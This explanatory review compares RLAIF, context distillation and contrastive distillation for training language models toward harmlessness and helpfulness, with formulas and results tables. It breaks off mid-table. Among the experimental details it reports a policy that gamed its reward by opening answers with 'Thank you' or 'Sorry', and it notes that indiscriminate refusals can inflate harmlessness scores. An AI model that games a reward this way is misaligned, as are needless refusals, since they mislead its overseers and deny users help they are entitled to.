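# Comparing RLAIF, Context Distillation and Contrastive Distillation on Harmlessness and Helpfulness

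## What it means to replace human labels with model feedback

RLAIF, context distillation and contrastive distillation are methods for training a language model to be helpful and harmless without paying people to judge its answers. A language model first learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a very large amount of text. This makes it good at continuing text, but it does not reliably answer questions or refuse dangerous ones, so developers train it further in a stage called post-training. The best-known post-training technique is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people compare pairs of answers and the model learns to produce the kind they prefer. *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022) reports that RLHF typically takes tens of thousands of these human labels.

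The three methods take their training signal from a model rather than from human labels. In RLAIF (reinforcement learning from AI feedback), a model compares answers. In context distillation, a model learns to answer without an instruction as it would with one. *RLCD* (Yang, Klein and colleagues, 2023) introduced contrastive distillation, which uses two opposite instructions to produce a better and a worse answer.

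RLHF is now only one part of post-training. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, places it between supervised fine-tuning and a newer kind of reinforcement learning in which the reward comes from an automatic check, such as whether a piece of code runs correctly. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, point out that automatic checks do not directly capture helpfulness, safety or tone. Because there is no answer key for whether a refusal is well judged, harmlessness training still relies on preferences, and it matters who or what supplies them.

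### The standard pipeline

Most later work follows the three steps OpenAI used to build InstructGPT, described in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022). First, contractors wrote good answers to about 13,000 prompts, and the model learned to imitate them. Contractors then compared the model's answers to 33,000 prompts. Finally, OpenAI trained the model with reinforcement learning on 31,000 prompts that had no human labels.

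The middle step produces the preference pairs. For one prompt the model samples two answers, which differ because sampling is random, and a person marks the better one. A second model, the preference model or reward model, then learns from many such pairs to give any answer a single score r. People supplied only choices, never scores, and the Bradley–Terry formula links the two:

P(a preferred to b) = sigmoid(r(a) − r(b)), where sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

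Two answers with equal scores each have a 50% chance of being preferred. An answer that scores one point higher than the other has a 73% chance, and one that scores two points higher has an 88% chance. Training adjusts the scores to make the recorded choices as probable as possible by minimizing −log sigmoid(r(winner) − r(loser)). This loss is about 0.31 when the winner scores one point higher than the loser and 1.31 when it scores one point lower. The formula uses only the difference between the two scores, so a score of 3 can be interpreted only relative to another answer's score.

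In the last step the policy, which is the model in training, writes an answer to a prompt and the preference model scores it. An algorithm called PPO (proximal policy optimization) then makes high-scoring answers more likely. The reward has a second term:

total reward = r(answer) − λ × KL(policy, starting model)

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence grows as the policy's probabilities move away from those of the starting model. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) explains that training penalizes this divergence because the preference model is accurate only on answers like those it learned from. A policy that drifts too far can also collapse into a few high-scoring answers.

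*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) demonstrates the first of these dangers. The team split their human comparisons in half, fitted a preference model to each half, then trained policies against one model and scored them with both. The scores agreed up to about 150,000 training samples and then diverged, with the model used in training giving the higher scores. Yet the team set λ, the weight on the KL penalty, at only 0.001. The penalty typically subtracted less than a tenth of a point from the reward, and they suspected that it might be unnecessary. Two experiments that both use PPO with a KL penalty can therefore constrain the policy to very different degrees, depending on λ.

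Context distillation relies solely on supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the simpler procedure in the first step. SFT takes a prompt with a finished answer and raises the probability of every token in that answer. Wang, Ramnath and colleagues (2024) derive in *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* that all tokens get the same weight, so the quality of the result depends on who or what wrote the answers. Unlike preference training, SFT doesn't show the model a worse answer to avoid. Lambert considers RLHF stronger across varied tasks but far more expensive.

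Direct preference optimization (DPO) keeps the preference pairs and drops the separate reward model. Rafailov and colleagues start from the same penalized reward as above and show that its best possible policy has an exact formula. Turned around, that formula expresses the reward through the policy's own probabilities, plus a term that depends only on the prompt. Bradley–Terry uses only differences between two answers to one prompt, so the extra term cancels and leaves a loss that needs no reinforcement learning:

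loss = −log sigmoid( β log[π(w) / π₀(w)] − β log[π(l) / π₀(l)] )

Here π(w) and π(l) are the probabilities the policy gives to the preferred and the rejected answer, π₀ is the starting model, and β serves the same purpose as λ. Each update makes the preferred answer more likely and the rejected one less likely, with the largest changes coming from pairs that the policy currently ranks the wrong way round. DPO's practical attraction is that it needs less memory than PPO, which by Wang and colleagues' count has to hold four models in memory at once. Yang and colleagues used PPO for their comparison and left DPO for later work.

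### Which human input goes and which stays

Even in RLHF, the reward during PPO comes from a model rather than a person. People contribute one step earlier, by providing the preference labels used to train that model. RLAIF, context distillation and contrastive distillation remove those labels but keep a good deal of other human input.

*Constitutional AI*, the work that introduced RLAIF, replaced human labels with model feedback for harmlessness only. A model labeled all 182,831 harmlessness comparisons, but the preference model trained on them also learned from 135,296 human comparisons for helpfulness. The researchers wrote 16 principles for the labeling model to apply, such as choosing the answer a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person would be more likely to give, and some worked examples of the task. Crowdworkers wrote 42,496 of the prompts meant to provoke harm, and a model generated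 the other 140,335 from examples. The assistant had also already learned helpfulness from human feedback before this training began.

Yang and colleagues went further and used no human preference labels for either harmlessness or helpfulness. They started with the pretrained version of LLaMA, a family of open models from Meta. For each task, they used a little over 40,000 existing conversations as prompts, with 16 pairs of opposite phrases for harmlessness and one pair for helpfulness. This approach is appealing because Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2023), in *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, estimate that labeling by model costs less than a tenth as much as labeling by people. The drawback is that a small set of phrases replaces tens of thousands of separate human judgments, and Yang and colleagues acknowledge that different wording could change their results.

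### Four roles for a model

Comparison tables are hard to read partly because one model can appear in several roles. The policy is the model that researchers train and then evaluate on its answers. The labeler picks the better of two answers to create training data. The teacher writes answers for the policy to imitate. The judge, a person or a model, compares the trained policies.

In one version of the experiment by Yang and colleagues, LLaMA-7B, a model with 7 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), produces its own training data. For RLAIF, it writes both answers to each prompt, labels them, and is then the starting point for the policy. For context distillation, it answers with an instruction in the prompt and then learns to give those answers without the instruction. In the other version, the 30-billion-parameter LLaMA-30B produces the training data, while the policy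 still starts from LLaMA-7B.

| Role | Rows marked 7B | Rows marked 30B |
|---|---|---|
| Policy | LLaMA-7B | LLaMA-7B |
| Labeler (RLAIF) | LLaMA-7B | LLaMA-30B |
| Teacher (context distillation) | LLaMA-7B | LLaMA-30B |
| Judge | People and GPT-4 | People and GPT-4 |

In their results, "RLAIF 30B" is a small policy trained on data from a larger model. Contrastive distillation has no labeler in either version, because the instruction used to generate each answer determines its label. Lee and colleagues also used a labeler much larger than the policy in their main experiment, with both models from Google's PaLM 2 family. They then tested a labeler the same size as the policy.

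### Helpfulness and harmlessness

The usual definitions of helpfulness and harmlessness come from Anthropic's *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (Askell, Bai and colleagues, 2021). A helpful assistant clearly attempts the task, as concisely as it can, and asks for details it lacks. A harmless assistant is neither offensive nor discriminatory, politely refuses to aid dangerous acts such as building a bomb, and takes care with sensitive advice. Askell and colleagues add that what counts as harmful varies with culture and circumstances.

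Most of the comparisons use training data from the Anthropic HH (helpful and harmless) dataset, whose labels are loosely defined. Bai and colleagues built it by having crowdworkers chat with a model that offered two answers at every turn. In the helpfulness task, workers asked for assistance and chose the more helpful and honest answer. In the harmlessness task, they tried to provoke bad behavior (red-teaming) and chose the more *harmful* answer, so the other answer counts as the harmless one. The core of the dataset has 44,000 helpfulness comparisons and 42,000 harmlessness comparisons. The researchers mostly let the workers decide what "helpful" and "harmful" meant. Roughly 20 people had supplied about 80% of the data when the team vetted its workers, and on a sample of some 320 comparisons, Anthropic's researchers agreed with the workers only about 63% of the time. A label in this dataset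 therefore records little more than which of two answers a fairly small group of people found worse.

The two goals also conflict. Someone who asks for help with a bank robbery can get a useful answer or a safe one. "I can't answer that" is a safe reply to any request, but a useless one. Bai and colleagues found that a preference model trained mainly on one of the two qualities did much worse than chance at predicting choices about the other. Some of their early policies recommended therapy to any user who expressed the slightest displeasure. They partly blamed their own design, in which workers always picked the worse answer. The resulting data show what to avoid but give little information about what a *good* reply to a harmful request looks like. Refusing is easy to learn and, when judged by such data, hard to improve on. A method can therefore gain on harmlessness just by declining more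 often, so harmlessness results need to be read alongside helpfulness results.

### Reading a win rate

Most comparisons report a win rate, the share of cases in which the judge prefers policy A's answer to policy B's for the same prompt. A win rate of 50% is a tie. The rate depends on both policies, so A's win rate can change even when A doesn't. InstructGPT won 85% of comparisons (plus or minus 3 points) against the original GPT-3 of the same size, but 71% (plus or minus 4) once Ouyang and colleagues added a few worked examples to GPT-3's prompt.

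Anthropic's papers often convert win rates into Elo scores, the rating system used in chess, where a lead of 100 points corresponds to winning about 64% of the time. This is the Bradley–Terry curve again in different units. For harmlessness, Lee and colleagues report a harmless rate instead of a win rate, because many pairs of answers were equally safe and evaluators could not sensibly rank them. The harmless rate is the percentage of answers that people considered harmless when looking at each one separately, so an 88% harmless rate is not comparable to an 88% win rate.

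Yang and colleagues use two measures. Human judges rated 200 examples per comparison on an eight-point scale, rescaled so that the two policies' averages add up to 9 and a tie is 4.5 each. GPT-4 picked a winner in 1,000 examples. When contrastive distillation is compared with context distillation on harmlessness, using LLaMA-7B data, the human averages are nearly tied at 4.51 to 4.49, but GPT-4 chose contrastive distillation 69.7% of the time. Some of that gap may come from the scales, since average preference strength and the share of wins can differ even for a single judge. Still, either result alone would give a different impression of how the methods compare. Yang and colleagues also compare each baseline only with contrastive distillation, so they don't compare RLAIF and context distillation directly.

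Any comparison of the three methods then has to answer three questions. Which method does best on harmlessness, and which on helpfulness? Was the comparison fair, or did one method have a better labeler, training recipe or choice of baseline? Would the result change with a different judge or definition of harmless?

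## How the three methods produce their training signal

Whether a comparison of these methods is fair depends on what each one feeds into training. Yang and colleagues run one innocent prompt, "Joe is so annoying", through all three in their conference slides on contrastive distillation. They simplified the example for illustration, so the answers quoted below show what the training data look like but aren't evidence of which method works best.

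### Context distillation

An instruction changes a model's answers only while it stays in the prompt, and it takes up space and computing time at every use. Askell and colleagues used a prompt of about 4,600 words, made up of 14 invented conversations in which an assistant is polite, helpful and accurate. Two of the researchers wrote it without optimizing it for any test, and none of the conversations shows the assistant refusing a dangerous request. Their models had a limit of 8,192 tokens, and the prompt left room for only about 1,500 tokens of other text. They introduced context distillation to keep the behavior without the prompt.

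Fine-tuning a model on the 14 conversations has a different effect from putting them in its prompt, as Askell and colleagues show with a toy example. A model with the numbers 1 to 63 in its prompt predicts 64 next. Fine-tuning on the same list instead teaches the model that texts tend to be lists starting at 1, so it doesn't predict 64 at the start of a new text. Prompting with a context C gives P(X|C), the probability of a text X coming after C. Fine-tuning on C changes P(X), the probability of X with nothing before it, and makes texts that resemble C more likely. An assistant should reply like a model with the good conversations in its prompt, which is P(X|C). Fine-tuning on so little text also risks overfitting.

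Context distillation therefore trains the model to match the probabilities it would give with the prompt in place:

L(θ) = KL( P₀(X|C) || P_θ(X) )

P₀ is the original model, which stays fixed and sees the prompt, and P_θ is the model being trained without it. At each position in the text, the KL divergence is the sum of P₀ × log(P₀ / P_θ) over all possible next tokens. Suppose that after "Joe is so annoying" the prompted model gives 60% to "I'm", 10% to "What" and 30% to everything else, while the unprompted model gives 20%, 50% and 30%. The divergence is 0.6 × log 3 + 0.1 × log 0.2, or about 0.50. Training lowers the divergence by making "I'm" more likely and "What" less likely, and it reaches zero when the two models' probabilities match.

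For context distillation, Askell and colleagues used existing text, half of it general pretraining data and half questions and answers from the website Stack Exchange. They put the prompt in front of each sample and had their largest model, with 52 billion parameters, compute the probabilities for each next token. They stored the 50 highest probabilities at each position, combined the rest into a 51st category, and trained models of all sizes to match these probabilities. The teacher in the original method therefore writes no answers. The smaller models also learned from a much larger one, so any improvement in them combines the effects of the prompt and a stronger teacher.

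In most later work, the teacher writes answers. *Learning by Distilling Context* (Snell, Klein and Zhong, 2022) gives the general recipe. A developer supplies a set of inputs, a detailed prompt for the teacher, a minimal prompt for the student, and a rule for extracting the final answer from the teacher's output. The model answers each input using the detailed prompt, and a copy of it then learns to produce the extracted answer when given the minimal prompt. The rule can remove intermediate reasoning, so the student can learn to answer directly where the teacher had to reason step by step.

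The simplest version of context distillation, which Yang and colleagues used as a baseline, is supervised fine-tuning on answers the model generated with an instruction in its prompt. For example, the model gets "Joe is so annoying" with an instruction that the reply should be harmless, and writes "I'm sorry to hear that. Could Joe just be having a bad day?" The training example pairs this reply with the prompt without the instruction.

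SFT on sampled answers and the KL loss have the same goal. For a prompt x and answers y that the teacher samples with the instruction,

KL = average of log P₀(y|x, C) − average of log P_θ(y|x)

Training can change only the second term, so it lowers the divergence by making the teacher's answers more probable. SFT does this too, but with less information, because a single sampled answer gives one token per position instead of the full set of probabilities. Snell and colleagues found the resulting updates noisy and approximated the full probabilities with 100 sampled tokens per position.

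The prompted model's behavior is the ceiling for context distillation, because the loss is lowest when the distilled model answers exactly as the prompted model would, and it penalizes better answers as well as worse ones. Liu, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *Direct Large Language Model Alignment Through Self-Rewarding Contrastive Prompt Distillation*, call the prompted model the method's theoretical upper limit. When Snell and colleagues distilled a set of task instructions, the student's score rose from 9.0 to 34.7, while the teacher scored 43.4.

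A distilled student can still score higher than the prompted model it learns from. In *On-Policy Context Distillation for Language Models*, Ye, Dong and colleagues (2026) distilled a prompt for a safety classification task, built largely from hate-speech datasets, into a small Llama model. Accuracy was 30.7% without the prompt, 69.5% with it and 83.3% after ordinary context distillation. Their own variant, which trains the student on answers it writes itself, reached 83.1%. They suggest that similar gains in mathematics and games arise because the student benefits from training problems the prompted model never saw. But these tasks have right answers, and practice may help less with open-ended replies.

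### RLAIF

In *Constitutional AI*, Bai and colleagues trained their assistant in two stages, and only the reinforcement learning stage is RLAIF. A short list of written principles, the "constitution", guides the model in both stages.

The supervised stage begins with an assistant that human feedback has made helpful but not harmless. The researchers give it a prompt meant to provoke harm, such as a request for help with hacking into a neighbor's wifi, and it usually complies. They then instruct it to write a critique identifying what is harmful about its answer, and next to rewrite the answer based on that critique. In their example, the model first recommends a fictitious hacking app, then notes in its critique that this invades the neighbor's privacy and may be illegal, and advises against it in the revision. For the Joe prompt, a first draft such as "I know, right? I hate Joe too!" might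 become a question about what Joe did.

The model goes through this cycle four times per prompt, each time with a randomly chosen pair of critique and revision instructions. There are 16 such pairs, separate from the 16 principles used for labeling. At first the model sometimes wrote a critique when it should have written a revision, so the researchers added worked examples. This process produced about 731,000 revised answers. The researchers fine-tuned a pretrained model on these and on about 271,000 answers from the helpful assistant to ordinary requests, which were included to keep the new model helpful. The training text contains only the original prompt and a revised answer, without the critiques or instructions. This stage closely resembles context distillation, because the model learns to give without instructions the answers it reached with them. Its main purpose is to change the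 model's typical answers enough that reinforcement learning needs less exploration.

In the RLAIF stage, the fine-tuned model writes two answers to the same prompt. The labeler, normally a pretrained model, gets a multiple-choice question made up of the conversation, one of the labeling principles, the two answers marked (A) and (B), and the words "The answer is:". It doesn't have to write anything. The researchers look up the probability it gives to "(A)" and to "(B)" as the next piece of text and rescale the two so that they add up to 1:

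label for A = P("(A)") / [ P("(A)") + P("(B)") ]

In the slides' example about Joe, the reply "That sucks. I don't know much about Joe, though" gets a label of 0.47, and "Could you say more about why you find Joe annoying?" gets 0.53. A labeler that gave 31% probability to "(A)", 35% to "(B)" and the rest to other continuations would produce these labels after the first two probabilities were rescaled to sum to 1.

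The preference model then trains on the fractions themselves:

loss = −0.47 × log sigmoid(r(A) − r(B)) − 0.53 × log sigmoid(r(B) − r(A))

This loss is lowest when B scores 0.12 points higher than A, so the preference model learns that the two replies are nearly equal. Rounding the labels to 0 and 1 would push the scores as far apart as possible, even though the preference is very slight. Bai and colleagues found that fractional labels worked much better than rounded ones. They suspect this is because the labeler's probabilities are fairly well calibrated, meaning that options it rates at 70% are right about 70% of the time.

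They also tried a version in which the labeler reasons step by step before choosing. The reasoning usually settles on one answer, so the labeler's probabilities come out close to 0 or 1. Policies trained on these labels gave more extreme answers, so the researchers restricted every label to between 40% and 60%. This limits the preference model's target score difference to about 0.41 points.

Each comparison uses one randomly chosen principle, and Bai and colleagues thought this variety made the preference model more robust. Several principles cover helpfulness as well as harmlessness, and one discourages answers that are "too preachy, obnoxious, or overly-reactive".

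Human comparisons for helpfulness make up about 43% of the preference model's training data, so the reward for helpfulness and harmlessness in the final reinforcement learning comes from a mix of human and model feedback. The policy starts as the same model that wrote the answer pairs. The researchers expected this to help because the preference model would then score answers like those it was trained on, at least early on.

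In later experiments, RLAIF refers to much simpler procedures. Yang and colleagues kept the 16 labeling principles but dropped the worked examples and the human helpfulness labels. Liu and colleagues gave their labeler just one principle, which was to choose the most helpful, honest and harmless response. Neither experiment tested the full Constitutional AI procedure.

### Contrastive distillation

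The two replies about Joe in the RLAIF example are hard to rank because both come from the same prompt. RLCD, a method by Yang and colleagues, instead turns each prompt p into a positive prompt p+ and a negative prompt p−, and the model answers each once. In the slides, the label that opens the assistant's turn has the word "harmless" in parentheses in p+ and "harmful" in p−. The answer to p+ is again "I'm sorry to hear that. Could Joe just be having a bad day?" The answer to p− insults Joe and adds "I really hate people like that".

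The answer to p+ automatically gets the label 1 and the answer to p− gets 0, without any person or model reading them first. If the model writes a nasty answer to p+ and a kind one to p−, the pair goes into the training data with the wrong label. Yang and colleagues rely on this happening less often than a labeler's mistakes on two similar answers. The pair is useful as long as the answer to p+ is the better of the two, even if it isn't very good.

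RLCD then follows the standard pipeline of training a preference model and running PPO, with the preference model also starting from the unaligned LLaMA-7B. Because the labels are 0 and 1, the loss always favors a larger gap between the two scores, and no pair can be labeled as nearly tied. The context distillation baseline runs SFT on answers from RLCD's positive prompts, without the negative answers, preference model or PPO.

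Everything depends on the wording of p+ and p−, for which Yang and colleagues give two rules:

1. The prompts should pull in opposite directions on the attribute in question, so that p+ is more likely than p− to produce, say, a harmless answer.
2. They should otherwise be worded as similarly as possible.

p+ and p− use similar wording because the preference model learns from any consistent difference between the two sets of answers. If p+ asked for a harmless answer in three polite sentences and p− just asked for a harmful one, the preference model might come to reward length or politeness. Yang and colleagues had a similar problem when their phrases mentioned politeness. The policy quickly learned to raise its reward by starting most answers with "Thank you" or "Sorry", so they removed many of those mentions. In their experience, similar wording often deserves more attention than a strong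 contrast, since the method amplifies even small hints.

RLCD uses 16 pairs of harmlessness phrases, each based on one of the labeling principles in *Constitutional AI*, and picks a pair at random for every prompt. For the principle of choosing the response that a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person would give, the phrases are "simulating a wise, ethical person" and "simulating a foolish, unethical person". Other pairs contrast an ethical and moral response with an unethical and immoral one, or a very kind person with a really evil one. Some pairs also mention helpfulness, as the corresponding principles do. The pair for helpfulness is "giving a helpful response" and "giving an unhelpful response". Matching phrases to principles keeps the human input to RLCD and RLAIF similar in content, although the phrases are shorter and less detailed than the principles.

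Many of the harmlessness prompts contain earlier turns in which the assistant behaved badly. In one, a user wants to ruin someone's reputation and the assistant has suggested forging a document. Yang and colleagues give such turns the opposite description from the new turn to increase the contrast. In p+, the old advice is described as an "unhelpful, dishonest, toxic response" and the new turn as a "helpful, honest, inoffensive response". In p−, the descriptions are swapped. This probably helps because language models tend to continue in the style of the preceding text, and the descriptions indicate that the next turn should differ from it. In this conversation, the model described the user's next plan as a bad idea when given p+ and encouraged it when given p−.

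*Curriculum-RLAIF* (2025) reuses the idea, treating contrastive pairs as easy training examples that need no labeling, alongside harder pairs sampled from a single prompt. *EvoLM* (2026) tests a milder contrast, in which the preferred answer comes from a prompt that includes a rubric (a list of criteria for a good answer) and the rejected one comes from the same prompt without it. The rejected answer is the model's ordinary response, so the model doesn't have to be prompted for bad behavior.

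### Adding a score to the contrast

The weak point of RLCD is that it never checks its labels. Liu and colleagues address this with DLMA (Direct Large Model Alignment), which generates pairs from contrastive prompts in the same way and then has the model score them. The score uses no multiple-choice question. It compares how probable each finished answer is under the two prompts:

R = log[ P(a₁|p+) / P(a₁|p−) ] − log[ P(a₂|p+) / P(a₂|p−) ]

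Here a₁ is the answer written with the positive prompt, a₂ is the one written with the negative prompt, and every probability also depends on the user's question. Suppose the kind reply about Joe has a log-probability of −20 under p+ and −32 under p−, a difference of 12. The insult has −30 under p+ and −22 under p−, a difference of −8. R is then 12 − (−8) = 20, a clear sign that the kind reply is correctly ranked above the insult. If each answer were about equally likely under both prompts, R would be close to zero.

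Liu and colleagues justify the method by assuming that a word which makes the reply more harmless is more likely under p+ than under p−, and that the ratio of the two probabilities measures how much the word improves the reply. For example, if a user writes "I hate my teacher" and the reply begins "That is", the next word could be "good", which encourages the user, or "not", which doesn't. Under this assumption, the sum of the log ratios over all tokens equals the reward for the whole answer minus a term that depends only on the question. That term is the same for both answers, so it cancels in the subtraction, as a similar term does in the derivation of DPO.

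Liu and colleagues admit that the assumption may be rather strong. It is most plausible for answers from the same model, which tend to be alike in other respects. Text from elsewhere can differ in style or topic, which also affects the probabilities. This fits their finding that the score was useful for the model's own answers but not for existing datasets.

R compares two answers, whereas PPO needs a reward for one answer at a time, so DLMA trains the policy with a modified form of DPO:

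loss = −log sigmoid( β log[π(a₁) / π₀(a₁)] − β log[π(a₂) / π₀(a₂)] − β₁ × clamp(R) )

The first two terms are the same as in ordinary DPO. The last is the margin by which the policy should come to favor a₁, and it grows with the score. Liu and colleagues set β to 0.1 and β₁ to 0.2, and clamp R between −40 and 40 so that no single pair dominates.

At the start of training, the policy equals the starting model, so the first two terms are zero. A pair with R = 20 then has a loss of about 4.0, and its gradient has 98% of the maximum weight. A pair with R = 0 has a loss of 0.69 and a weight of 50%, as every pair would in ordinary DPO. A score of R = −20 suggests that the answers are the wrong way round. The loss is then 0.02 and the weight is less than 2%, so pairs that look mislabeled have almost no effect on the policy, although DLMA never swaps their labels.

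Liu and colleagues took their harmlessness phrases from RLCD, but the prompts they print put a description only on the final turn and leave earlier turns unmarked. They used the same contrastive prompts for their RLCD baseline, so it may lack the reversed descriptions that Yang and colleagues added to increase the contrast.

### Other meanings of "distillation" and "contrastive"

In ordinary knowledge distillation, a student model learns to imitate a different and usually stronger teacher, and gains from the teacher's better parameters. *Instruct, Not Answer* (2026) defines the loss as the average KL divergence per token between teacher and student when both have the *same* prompt. Snell and colleagues point out that in context distillation, teacher and student start with identical parameters, and the student gains from the teacher's longer prompt. *Doc-to-LoRA* (2026) likewise defines context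 distillation as self-distillation.

This distinction doesn't hold in every experiment. When LLaMA-30B writes the answers and LLaMA-7B learns from them, the teacher has both a better prompt and better parameters. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that their experiments with the larger model can be seen as comparing ways to distill one model into another. The name "contrastive distillation" is also a little misleading, because in RLCD the policy never imitates the positive answers, which affect it only through the preference model.

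"Contrastive" also has an established meaning in machine learning. Contrastive representation learning trains a network to turn inputs into vectors (lists of numbers), with similar inputs close together and dissimilar ones far apart. In a version that *CLARIFY* (2025) describes, the loss for a similar pair is the squared distance between the two vectors, and a dissimilar pair adds to the loss only if its vectors are closer than a set margin. RLCD and DLMA instead use contrasting prompts to produce answers, and training compares the scores or probabilities of those answers, without a contrastive loss on vectors.

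The table compares the procedures and lists Constitutional AI's supervised stage separately because many experiments called RLAIF omit it.

| Method | Who writes the answers | Who labels them | Are bad answers used? | What trains the policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Context distillation (original) | No one; the teacher assigns probabilities to existing text | No one | No | Fine-tuning with a KL loss |
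| Context distillation (SFT version) | The teacher, with an instruction | No one | No | SFT |
| Constitutional AI, supervised stage | A helpful assistant that revises its own drafts | No one | Only as drafts to revise | SFT |
| RLAIF | A model, twice from the same prompt | The labeler, through its probabilities for "(A)" and "(B)" | Yes, as the less preferred answer | Preference model and PPO |
| Contrastive distillation (RLCD) | A model, once from p+ and once from p− | No one; the prompt determines the label | Yes, deliberately produced | Preference model and PPO |
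| DLMA | The starting model, once from p+ and once from p− | The prompt determines the order, and the model's probabilities set the margin | Yes, deliberately produced | Modified DPO |

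## What the direct comparisons found

The two experiments that test RLAIF, context distillation and contrastive distillation (RLCD) side by side date from 2023 and 2024, and neither trained a model larger than 13 billion parameters. In both, RLCD was the safest of the three or tied for safest. Context distillation was often close behind on harmlessness. RLAIF did badly with small labelers but nearly caught up when a 30-billion-parameter model produced its data. Newer experiments leave out context distillation, and in the best documented of them, RLAIF with a 70-billion-parameter labeler has a small lead.

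### The two experiments

Yang and colleagues trained LLaMA-7B on three tasks. The first uses conversations from the HH dataset that tend to provoke harmful answers, and the second uses HH conversations in which the user wants help. In the third, the model outlines a story from a short premise, which takes more planning and requires several qualities at once. For this task, RLCD used contrasting openings such as "Here is a possible outline with some interesting twists and turns" and "Here is a very generic outline". The RLAIF labeler was asked to pick the outline that was more interesting, better formatted or more relevant to the premise.

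The training data came from either LLaMA-7B or LLaMA-30B. Annotators from Surge AI compared RLCD with each baseline 200 times, and GPT-4 did so 1,000 times. For harmlessness, the judges chose the answer that was more socially acceptable, ethical or inoffensive. The instructions encouraged the annotators to go with their initial reaction. GPT-4 had to choose one answer, and if it refused or had no preference, each answer got half a win. The judges also rated helpfulness on the harmlessness prompts, because several of the labeling principles cover both.

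The first number in each cell below is RLCD's average human score, where 4.50 is a tie. The second is the share of GPT-4 comparisons that RLCD won.

| RLCD against | Harmlessness | Helpfulness on harmlessness prompts | Helpfulness | Story outlines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained LLaMA-7B (RLCD data from 7B) | 5.44 / 82.8% | 5.30 / 77.0% | 6.52 / 90.7% | 6.02 / 76.0% |
| RLAIF (data from 7B) | 5.62 / 84.8% | 4.64 / 71.0% | 5.88 / 85.4% | 5.97 / 78.5% |
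| Context distillation (data from 7B) | 4.51 / 69.7% | 4.69 / 67.7% | 5.73 / 89.5% | 5.67 / 71.8% |
| Untrained LLaMA-7B (RLCD data from 30B) | 5.59 / 78.9% | 5.45 / 78.3% | 6.42 / 81.3% | 5.03 / 55.7% |
| RLAIF (data from 30B) | 4.71 / 60.3% | 4.50 / 55.3% | 4.51 / 47.8% | 4.76 / 35.9% |
| Context distillation (data from 30B) | 4.80 / 64.5% | 4.88 / 69.3% | 5.72 / 74.9% | 5.78 / 62.2% |

Liu and colleagues used Llama 2, the successor to LLaMA, with 7 and 13 billion parameters. Each model generated its own training data, so none learned from a larger model. Before applying any of the methods, they fine-tuned the models on Alpaca, a dataset of instructions with answers, whereas Yang and colleagues started from a model that had only been pretrained. Liu's team tested the models on 2,000 prompts from each of three sets: the harmlessness and helpfulness halves of the HH dataset, and PKU-SafeRLHF,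 a safety dataset from Peking University. GPT-4 gave each of the two answers being compared a single score from 1 to 10 covering harmlessness, helpfulness and detail. It was told to prioritize helpfulness on the helpfulness half of HH and harmlessness on the other two sets.

The study was designed to test DLMA, the method it introduced, so GPT-4 compared DLMA with each baseline but never compared the baselines with each other. The table gives the percentages of comparisons that DLMA won, lost and tied.

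| DLMA against | PKU-SafeRLHF | HH-Harmless | HH-Helpful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 55 / 8 / 37 | 58 / 19 / 23 | 46 / 15 / 39 |
| RLAIF 7B | 56 / 8 / 36 | 59 / 21 / 20 | 48 / 14 / 38 |
| Context distillation 7B | 42 / 15 / 43 | 51 / 22 / 27 | 43 / 18 / 39 |
| RLCD 7B | 43 / 25 / 32 | 41 / 27 / 32 | 39 / 21 / 40 |
| Llama 2 13B | 57 / 8 / 35 | 60 / 15 / 25 | 52 / 14 / 34 |
| RLAIF 13B | 55 / 11 / 34 | 52 / 14 / 34 | 47 / 18 / 35 |
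| Context distillation 13B | 49 / 16 / 45 | 55 / 16 / 29 | 46 / 21 / 33 |
| RLCD 13B | 43 / 24 / 33 | 49 / 20 / 21 | 41 / 20 / 39 |

Two of these results don't add up to 100. The comparison with 13B context distillation on PKU-SafeRLHF adds up to 110, and the one with 13B RLCD on HH-Harmless adds up to 90. The mistakes are probably in the ties, because the printed wins and losses match the average leads that Liu and colleagues report for these two datasets (35.6 and 33.9 points). If so, the ties should be 35 and 31, and DLMA's leads don't change.

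The perplexity results in the same work should be disregarded. Liu and colleagues measured perplexity to see whether training had damaged the models' writing. Perplexity is higher the less probable a text is according to another model, in this case GPT-3. Of the 12 perplexities they print for the starting model and the three baselines, 11 are identical to figures in Yang and colleagues' appendix, and the other differs by 0.01. Yet the earlier figures are for LLaMA rather than Llama 2 and for different prompts. For example, the HH-Helpful column in one table matches the story outline column in the other. Different models answering different prompts would not normally produce such similar perplexities.

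### Harmlessness

RLCD's clearest win on harmlessness was over RLAIF with LLaMA-7B data. Human raters scored it 5.62 to RLAIF's 3.38, and GPT-4 preferred it in 84.8% of comparisons. But RLCD beat the untrained LLaMA-7B by almost as much, so by this measure the RLAIF policy was no safer than a model with no harmlessness training. A reward model trained on human labels did score the RLAIF policy well above the untrained model, so the training may have had some effect. Still, RLCD's large margin over RLAIF reflects LLaMA-7B's weakness as a labeler more than the strength of RLCD.

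With LLaMA-30B data, most of that gap disappeared. People gave RLCD an average score of 4.71 and RLAIF 4.29 on the eight-point scale, and GPT-4 preferred RLCD 60.3% of the time. The average gap of 0.42 is less than half the one-point difference between two answers when a person expresses the weakest possible preference.

Yang and colleagues report in their abstract that RLCD outperforms both baselines on all three tasks with both sizes of data-generating model. On harmlessness, its advantage over context distillation depends on the judge. With LLaMA-7B data, people rated the two methods equally and only GPT-4 preferred RLCD. With LLaMA-30B data, people slightly favored RLCD, and GPT-4's preference for it was a little weaker than with the 7B data.

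Yang and colleagues repeated the 7B experiment with instructions that mentioned only harmlessness and related qualities, not helpfulness. GPT-4 again preferred RLCD, choosing it over RLAIF in 80.3% of comparisons and over context distillation in 69.1%. However, many of RLCD's answers now had little to do with the conversation.

Liu and colleagues scored the answers from all three methods with the same public cost model, which works like a preference model but gives higher scores to more harmful text.

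| Method | PKU-SafeRLHF, 7B | HH-Harmless, 7B | PKU-SafeRLHF, 13B | HH-Harmless, 13B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 6.28 | 9.75 | 6.05 | 10.04 |
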